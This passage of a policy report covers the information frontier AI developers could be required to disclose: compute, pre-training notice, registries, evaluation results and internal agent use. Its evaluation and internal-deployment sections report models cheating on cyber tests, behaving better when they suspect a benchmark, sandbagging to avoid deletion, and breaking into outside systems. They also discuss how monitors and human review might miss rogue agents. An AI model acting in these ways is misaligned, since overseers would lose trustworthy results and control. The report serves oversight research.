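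Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests a broader version of this check. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's compute, data and performance. A developer's figures for run length, compute, dataset size and expected capability should therefore be consistent with each other. If they aren't, officials can ask about the specific discrepancy.

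Outsiders without access to a developer's records can badly misjudge how much compute it used to train a model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

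In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, a skilled outsider who estimates the size of models from prices and hardware, revised his guess for the Claude Opus 4 series after one sentence from the company. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which works out at 3×10^26 operations. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7×10^25 operations. This lowered his estimate by a factor of four, from well above the legal threshold to below it.

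Cloud companies could give regulators a second source of information. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required operators of computing clusters to assess the plans of any customer using enough computing to train a covered model. Such a rule would do little to check developers that own their chips, but it could reveal developers unknown to regulators. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing.

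### What compute can and can't decide

A compute figure helps governments decide whom the law covers and when to look more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it as a first filter that triggers notification and then evaluations, whose results can inform the choice of safeguards. The figure is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because two models with the same compute can differ greatly in their training data, in what reinforcement learning rewarded, and in how well the company protects the weights.

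Kaplan's disclosure shows a problem even with the first use. SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would not need one, even if it advanced the frontier. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but under SB 53 it could stop doing so for such models.

The compute threshold is becoming less effective because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Estimates of the rate differ. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the gain at about sixfold a year. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling every 16 months, a rate that OpenAI measured on image classifiers in 2020. At the slower rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 model with 3.5×10^25 operations in two years. At the faster rate, it would need only 2.8×10^24,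 which is below even the EU's threshold.

A fixed threshold also covers too many models over time. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more models cross it, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

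Raising the compute threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable but exempts more of the efficient ones. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the threshold every two years and consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, but allows only increases. Since those gains are a reason to lower the threshold, this looks like a drafting mistake or a concession to industry. A threshold defined relative to the largest known training run would partly limit growth in the number of covered models, but it wouldn't help cover efficient ones.

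### Other ways to draw the line

A good definition under SB 53 is simple, can be verified by outsiders, and lets a company work out before training whether the law will cover it. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

Revenue does well on all three counts, since accountants already audit it, but it measures how much a company sells. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. Spending is more relevant. The FRONTIER Act's spending test covers developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for the money. That prevents some bookkeeping tricks, but a small team that distils or modifies someone else's model may spend very little.

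A capability threshold covers a model because of what it can do. The public cares about this, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has built it and tested it properly. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, combined a capability requirement with six measures of size, including a $10 billion valuation, 500 AI staff and the usual 10^26 operations. A new state commission would have set the capability threshold (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

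AI companies have lately proposed a measure of their own, pre-training loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Both companies have now published their loss curves. Unlike compute, loss reflects gains in efficiency. But it doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, and it depends on the text used for the test, so a regulator would have to choose that text and keep it secret.

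| Measure | Known before training? | How an outsider can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Training logs, chip-hours, bills | Efficient and distilled models |
| Revenue | Yes | Audited accounts | Well-funded labs with few sales |
| Spending | Yes | Accounts and invoices | Cheap models built on others' work |
| Pre-training loss | Roughly, from smaller runs | Testing the model on secret text | Gains from reinforcement learning |
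| Capability | No | Repeating the tests | Abilities that weak testing fails to find |

The best rule probably uses spending or compute to decide which companies must report, then covers every model they train that matches or beats their earlier ones on a few named tests. That would cover the efficient Claude models. It would still miss a small company with an unusually clever method, which the capability test would have to catch.

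A regulator might also ask how a company divides all of its computing, since a figure for one training run leaves out the experiments that made the run efficient. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes such a breakdown. Its weak point is the labels, because companies could reframe their work to avoid a limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a classification that holds up when companies do this, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss actual capabilities research. They point out that the definition that is hardest to game counts everything an AI company does.

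### Notice before training

Under the state laws, the public first hears about a model when the developer releases it. The abandoned federal rule of 2024 would have given officials earlier warning. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

Belfield lists what a company could report before a large training run, and each item has a fairly clear use. With the start and end dates, a government testing body can book staff and have its tests ready when training finishes. Officials can use the expected compute to see whether the run is likely to cross a legal threshold. If a national cybersecurity agency knows where the cluster is and who owns it, it knows what to help protect and whom to call. Given the names of the evaluators and the number of weeks they will have, an official can later compare the plan with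 what happened, and can ask why if the company promised eight weeks of outside testing but allowed two.

Governments should treat a developer's statement of a model's expected capability as a forecast. It is still worth having in writing, because they can compare it with the test results a few months later and learn how well the developer predicts the capabilities of its own models.

Companies object mainly to the paperwork and the loss of commercial secrecy. The paperwork objection is weaker because, as Belfield points out, nobody starts a training run this expensive without already knowing when, where and how it will happen. Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a rival that knew the dates and the compute could guess the release date and the cost. Belfield proposes giving governments the full details and the public less. Little would be lost, since most of the uses described above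 are by governments.

A harder problem is deciding when training starts. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both keep pre-training models they have already built. If so, a rule tied to a "new training run" may rarely apply. A better trigger would be any plan to add more than a set amount of compute, say 10^25 operations, to a new or existing model.

Notice would also make other policies workable. Recommendations that California's governor released in November 2026 would require independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Testers can't examine a model during a run they don't know about. Notice would also help officials check voluntary pledges. Nesov mentions that Anthropic has put off a large pre-training run until January 2027. If the company had filed the planned date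 and cluster, an official could check the logs to see whether it kept its pledge.

### Registries

A registry is a permanent list. Its most basic use is legal, since a company that registers names someone who can receive a lawsuit or an order. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national registry of frontier models, based on existing ones for drugs, chemicals and nuclear material. Developers would register each model before deployment, giving its size, compute, training data, hardware, security and test results, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. The registry would not grant licences. The government would keep the entries confidential and would fine developers a percentage of their yearly turnover if they failed to register.

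The proposal would cleverly require businesses that use a frontier model to verify that it is on the registry. These customers would then do much of the enforcement, and an unregistered developer would lose sales well before a court fined it. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in a model, officials could also use the registry to look up who was responsible for the model and which related models might share the flaw.

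The FRONTIER Act would require less information. Large developers would have to file an annual statement listing their offices, main owners and three points of contact, and could not legally develop or operate a frontier model without one. The penalty is $10,000 a day, a trivial sum for these companies. Officials could use this register of companies to find the right person to contact, but it would not show which models exist.

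The proposal by McKernon and colleagues also has a gap, because a model gets no entry if the company never deploys it. Regulators could close this gap by opening the entry when the developer gives notice of training, then adding the compute, test results and release date as they come in. Each entry should also name any model that the new one was built on or learned from, so that an official who saw a small student model could trace it to its teacher.

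### Training data

Descriptions of training data are useful when they answer a narrow question. Belfield gives the example of biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses. If a developer has trained a model on a lot of this data, an official should send biology evaluators to that model first. He also suggests asking what the developer did to prevent data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves. The answer would interest a cybersecurity agency, particularly if the government planned to use the model.

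Developers resist questions about training data more than most. Good data gives a company an advantage, and some critics allege that companies also fear copyright suits if they reveal what they copied from the web. A confidential filing keeps the information from competitors but only partly addresses the fear of lawsuits, since a court might order the company to produce the filing.

An inspector can search 40 trillion tokens of training data for particular virus genomes, or check whether a random sample matches the developer's description. This works only if the description answers specific questions. A request to "describe the training data" will get an answer like "a mixture of public, licensed and synthetic text", which is true of nearly every model. The rule should require developers to report how many tokens the model trained on, what share other models generated and which models those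 were, and whether the data included named categories of dangerous material. The first two answers are also used to calculate compute.

### How these items do on the four tests

Training compute easily meets the criteria for required disclosure, provided that the law fixes one way of counting it. Officials can use it to decide what the law covers, inspectors can check it against logs and bills, and every developer can report it in the same units. Reporting it takes almost no work, since the company already has the number. It would be worth requiring even if legislators used it only to learn that the coverage threshold had stopped working. Officials shouldn't read a low figure as a sign that a model is safe.

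Before a training run, developers should give the government confidential notice of the run's dates, planned compute, clusters and testing arrangements. A registry adds little information, but it makes the other items easier to find and compare, so it is worth having once there are too many models for an official to remember. Governments should ask specific questions about training data instead of requesting general descriptions, which are too hard to compare. The question about biological data should take priority, because the answer can change which team of evaluators the government sends, and when.

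## Asking for evaluation results

Compute gives officials a rough idea of which models to worry about. To find out what a model can do, they need evaluation results, which developers often report in a sentence like "the model solved 12 of 50 tasks and does not provide meaningful uplift". Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model, compared with using existing tools such as a search engine. An inspector can check the score against the test records, but the claim about uplift is an interpretation that depends on whom the company imagines using the model and how closely it thinks the 50 tasks resemble a real attack.

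### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a set of tasks. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about bioweapons. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for planning and reasoning. One sample question, with any dangerous details blacked out, would have shown which kind they were.

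The tester then chooses which version of the model to test. If she tests the finished product, which the developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests, a low score may reflect those refusals rather than the model's ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), warns that results from safeguarded versions alone make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a way around the safeguards.

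An evaluation result can depend as much on the number of attempts as on the model. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten tries. Both figures are accurate, but 65% is more relevant to a hacker, who can rerun an attack program until it works. Someone growing a virus may need weeks for each attempt, so 10% is more relevant there.

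Scoring rules can hide progress. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models can find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. The test's makers later ran both models on a harder version, which requires models to identify every correct answer to a question, and o3 beat o1 by 44% to 35%.

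A score also needs something to compare it with. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

An inspector could in principle find a record that disproves the claims discussed so far, but setting the pass mark, the score at which the developer would call the model dangerous, requires judgement. In Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, teams used the model on research problems, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its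 higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, a company can look at any result and then set the threshold slightly above it.

### What a score of zero allows

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a dangerous task in all 50 attempts. If the model's true success rate is p, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

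p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The true success rate could therefore be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. A model with a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. At a rate of 5.8%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once.

When every attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Testers need 299 failures in a row to bring that limit below 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%. Scores above zero are uncertain too. A model that solves 12 of 50 tasks has a success rate of 24%, but its plausible success rate on similar tasks is roughly 14% to 37%, so a rival that solved 17 isn't clearly more capable.

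These limits account only for chance. They assume that the attempts were independent and that the testers gave the model everything a real attacker would give it. If the testers left out a tool the model needed, it could fail 3,000 times and an official would learn only how it performs without that tool.

### A standard for reporting

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, charities and AI companies. Most of the criteria would also suit cybersecurity tests. Some are basic, such as the number of questions and the exact model version. Others would be new to many readers of system cards. For instance, the developer should say what evidence would disprove its conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

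A regulator could turn the checklist into a form like this one, which also separates public from confidential answers:

| Part | What the developer should report | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Task set** | Number and type of tasks, with a sample | Public; full set for government |
| **Model version** | Exact version and active safeguards | Public |
| **Elicitation** | Prompts, tools, extra training and computing per attempt | Government; summary for the public |
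| **Attempts** | Number per task, with average and best results | Public |
| **Scoring** | What counts as a success, who graded it and how often graders agreed | Public |
| **Human baseline** | Who the people were, how they worked and what they scored | Public |
| **Pass mark** | The score that would change the conclusion, and the date the developer set it | Public, unless it reveals a dangerous detail |
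| **Conclusion** | The developer's interpretation and any dissent, apart from the results | Public |

When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, which then adds a statement to the report. An agency that receives confidential filings could do this itself. Their standard grades only how well a test is reported, so a bad test can get full marks if the developer describes it well.

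Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. On any single test, Anthropic's Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report at most 5 of 19. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so the companies could make much of the improvement by copying one another. None of the reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

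Mowshowitz's complaint about Mythos 5.2 suggests that the last of these gaps was still open in late 2026. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 reporting format, would help to close it because it has a field for the decision a result would trigger. A developer that fills in that field before the test will find it harder to change the threshold afterwards.

### Models that recognise a test

Some evaluations measure what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers looked for attempts to sabotage safety research and measured whether the models could tell the simulation from real work. If a model can tell, its good behaviour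 in the simulation may not carry over to real work.

A regulator should ask how often a model suspects it is being tested, both in evaluations and in real use. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that the model can recognise tests. If it suspected a test in 96% of real use too, it would have no way to behave well only in evaluations.

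She should also ask whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. (Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.) The same line only cut Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one line in one environment, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make a clean result on an obvious test close to worthless.

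Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during simulated situations and found awareness of being tested connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) rightly criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers need the size and direction of the effect to correct the published results.

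Reading what models write won't reliably reveal whether they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and mentioned this in 11% of interactions. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, gave Opus 4.6's evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment.

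Tests of ability are more reliable when a model knows it is being tested. That knowledge alone doesn't enable it to produce a working attack, so a high score is still evidence of ability. A low score is less reliable because a model may fail on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

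### Cheating and worn-out tests

High scores have a different weakness because a model may get them by cheating. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, a model must break into simulated systems to find hidden strings of text, while following set rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models it covers broke the rules in some runs, with rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The AI Security Institute treats these rates as lower bounds, since its monitor may miss some cases.

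A developer that counts these shortcuts as solutions will overstate the skill the test was meant to measure. But discarding them can hide more serious misbehavior. In one test that the institute had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. A report should give the score with and without solutions that broke the rules, and describe the worst cases.

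Tests also wear out as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how much one question helps to tell models apart:

usefulness = φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is largest when the question's difficulty matches the ability of the best models, and it decreases for easier or harder questions. Exposure runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers or models can fully predict, perhaps because it appeared in the training data. If the best models improve but the questions stay the same, nearly all the questions become too easy, and the total score stops distinguishing a strong model from a stronger one. The o1 and o3 scores of 59% may be an example, since Reed and colleagues suspect that the easier version of the virology test had reached its limit.

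A worn-out test can still support the conclusion that a model is dangerous, but not the claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the test procedures while keeping a changing pool of questions secret. They expect private companies to spend too little on this, because everyone benefits from a good test but its maker captures only part of the value. Their evidence that expert question-writers are scarce comes from micro1, a company in that market. The economic argument doesn't depend on that evidence, and is a good reason for governments to pay for some of the tests.

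### A trial with people

Even a fresh, well-run test on a computer may be a poor guide to what people could do with the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

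Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, and five (6.6%) did so without them. At the time, leading models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A developer could truthfully summarise this as "no significant uplift", which a hurried official might read as no uplift. So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect an uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the actual rates, if a model doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant effect.

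Other results from the trial suggest that models helped a little. With models, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Some benefit is therefore probable, but an effect much above 2.6 times is unlikely for novices like these.

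Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case. Four in ten people with access to models never uploaded an image for them to analyse, and a more skilled user might have got much more help from them. Models have also improved a great deal since the trial ended in August 2025. Its results came out the following February, so a regulator who waited for a trial of every model would usually get results for an old model.

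Trials are better used to check how far to trust the quicker tests. If a benchmark score rises from 40% to 80% between two models, and novices do no better with the second in a large enough trial, an official has less reason to worry about the next rise in that benchmark. She would still have to repeat the trial every year or two, because people also get better at using models.

### How a result slowed Astra

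In August 2026, test results changed what OpenAI did with Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Company leaders make the decision after advice from an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees them.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on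 Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. It also slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave fuller evidence and said that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days during the test. In separate work with experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

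The browser and operating system results resemble what the threshold describes, so they are much stronger evidence than the perfect score. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI had to use judgement to get from these examples to "many". It had a commercial reason to judge the other way, which makes its conclusion easier to believe.

Astra's good results deserve more caution. OpenAI also set traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is less reassuring if OpenAI ran few tests or if Astra recognised the trap.

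The test results explain only part of what followed. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI links the two-week pause to a different event, in which other OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. The Astra results led OpenAI to halt insufficiently secure work on that model, and they account for at least part of the delay and the later limits on its release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

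Astra is not the only example. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. These companies also acted because tests had not shown their models to be safe, without waiting for proof of danger. A regulator can follow the same approach by asking developers which risks their tests rule out.

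OpenAI announced the Astra finding weeks before release. A more secretive company could have withheld it until the transparency report that SB 53 requires at release.

### Which results to demand

Evaluation results pass the first of the four tests because they can lead an official to send inspectors, warn software makers or, if she has the power, restrict a model. They pass the other three only if the rule requires more than the summary that satisfies SB 53.

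The rule should require results for each test, in a fixed format like the one above. The government should set a minimum number of attempts and a minimum standard of elicitation for compulsory tests. Developers should keep full transcripts of all dangerous-capability tests, including optional ones, so that inspectors or outside evaluators can rerun a sample. For tests of behaviour, developers should run the same scenario with and without signs that it is a test and report how often the behaviour occurs in each case.

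Developers should file their pass marks before testing starts. They should have to notify the government within days if they can't rule out that a model has reached their highest danger level, whether or not they plan to release it. They should put their conclusions in a separate part of the form, so that officials can read the scores first.

Most of this information is inexpensive to provide because leading developers already run such tests and have the records. The danger of a leak is a greater concern than the expense. A leak could help an attacker or spoil a secret test, so the government should keep the test questions and the details of elicitation confidential. Trials with people cost far more and take months. Governments should commission one for the whole industry every year or two, rather than require one for each model, and include enough participants to detect a doubling of the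 success rate.

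## Asking how models are used inside the company

A developer's staff may use a model for real work for weeks or months before the developer publishes a transparency report on it. Much of that work goes to agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a code editor. At OpenAI, daily spending on agents per researcher rose from about $150 in early July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the jump began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

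*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August. By November, Claude had written more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

A model can be riskier inside the company than outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that employees often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that internal agents may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs. Customers, journalists and rival firms notice when a released model misbehaves, but they cannot observe an internal one. An agent that does AI research can also affect later models, for instance by tampering with their training data or the tests meant to catch their faults.

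METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

### What the laws request

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. New York has also adopted California's requirement for periodic summaries of risk from internal use, and the FRONTIER Act would add a federal version. Kwon and Casper point out that some duties in the state laws apply when a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but the laws don't define the word or specify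 which changes to an internal system require a new report before the next one is due.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring facts. Its model reports must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. But developers must provide these detailed reports when they put a model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that the main document for a model kept internal is the company's general safety framework.

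Geography widens the gap. The RAISE Act requires a link to New York, so it probably doesn't reach a model that a company trains and uses only in California. The EU's AI Act can cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for systems built and used solely for scientific research, but it's doubtful that this helps a European official with a model used only inside a San Francisco office. A federal law would solve the problem within the United States, provided that its duties don't depend on release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, another bill in Congress, would let regulators demand code and model weights, but Kwon and Casper find that its enforcement provisions apply only once a company releases the system.

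As Kwon and Casper note, the state laws call for an assessment of the risk but not the underlying data. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 illustrates the difference. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An official who had only the public version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to 2.

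### From assessments to facts

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions that would fill much of this gap. The questions cover any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use the model too. This is sensible, because a developer could otherwise avoid the questions about a model by releasing a more restricted version of it.

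The questions fall under four headings. On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, how the internal models score on tests of AI research, and what share of the computing power it uses to run models goes to internal ones. On usage, it would list the tasks the models are used for and say whether agents typically run for seconds, hours or days without a person steering them. On safety mitigations, it would describe its monitoring systems and the attempts to fool them. On governance, it would say which uses are prohibited, who has access, and what it plans to do if a model behaves badly.

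For companies that find the whole list too much, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities: the behaviours that the company watches for and its planned responses, how internal models differ in capability from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Only the last requires a number, and companies could answer the other three with the same careful prose that they already submit under the laws.

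Pistillo and colleagues, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, supply more of the numbers. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to agents, and they divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Agents already do so much of the work that measures of quantity, such as the share of code they write, are no longer very informative. The proposed standard therefore concentrates on review and decisions.

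The two proposals fit together fairly well. A drafter could turn them into a form like this:

| Question | What the developer should report | How an inspector could check | What an official could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which models run?** | Every internal model, its start date, the model it came from and its main tasks | Logs of the jobs each model ran | Send evaluators before release |
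| **With what permissions?** | Whether agents can start training runs, change training code or alter monitoring, and how much computing they can spend without approval | Access settings and spending limits | Order a security inspection |
| **How much research do they do?** | For each type of task, the number that staff handed over, the share completed unaided and the level of automation | People regrade a sample of the work | Require more frequent reports |
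| **How much activity is monitored?** | The shares that automated monitors cover, that they flag and that people read | Monitoring logs from every platform | Inspect the platforms left out |
| **What gets through?** | The share of deliberately planted flaws that nobody stopped | Watch a test or plant the flaws | Press for better review |
| **Who can stop them?** | The people with that power, and the time from an agent's action to a flag, a review and a halt | Incident records and drills | Know whom to call in an emergency |
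| **Which decisions stay with people?** | A list, with every case in which an agent made one anyway | Approval records | Investigate the breach |

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A law would need to define "significantly". Giving agents a new permission from the second row would be a good trigger for an early report, because a company has to change a setting to do it and the change leaves a record.

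### Counting what people review

Anthropic's monitoring figures cover only its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of the flagged ones. That implies there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the platform, so people read roughly one in every one to two million.

The one-in-a-million figure is weak evidence about safety, however alarming it sounds. Reading 50 cases might be enough if the automated monitors reliably passed the worst ones upward, but even 5,000 wouldn't help if the monitors missed the worst ones. A second monitor at Anthropic checks actions before agents take them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article on the company's figures, reports that this monitor intervened in about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions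 in August. That rate could mean that the agents behave well or the monitor is lax.

Planted flaws can help distinguish between these explanations. Pistillo and colleagues suggest inserting faults, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly inserts images of fictitious weapons into screeners' X-ray feeds. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws. Its monitors flag 180, but a filter or a tired reviewer dismisses ten of those flags. Thirty flaws get through, a miss rate of 15%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 21%. The rule should count a flaw as caught only if someone acted on it, since most flags never reach a person. Even then, the test probably understates the miss rate, because reviewers and models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

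Companies have tested their automated monitors in this way. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people behind them.

How quickly a company responds to flags also matters. In one case at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to end the run. A sudden surge in flags would cause longer delays. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear. The company would surely assign more reviewers in an emergency, but an official can't tell how many it has available unless she asks.

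### What OpenAI's figures show

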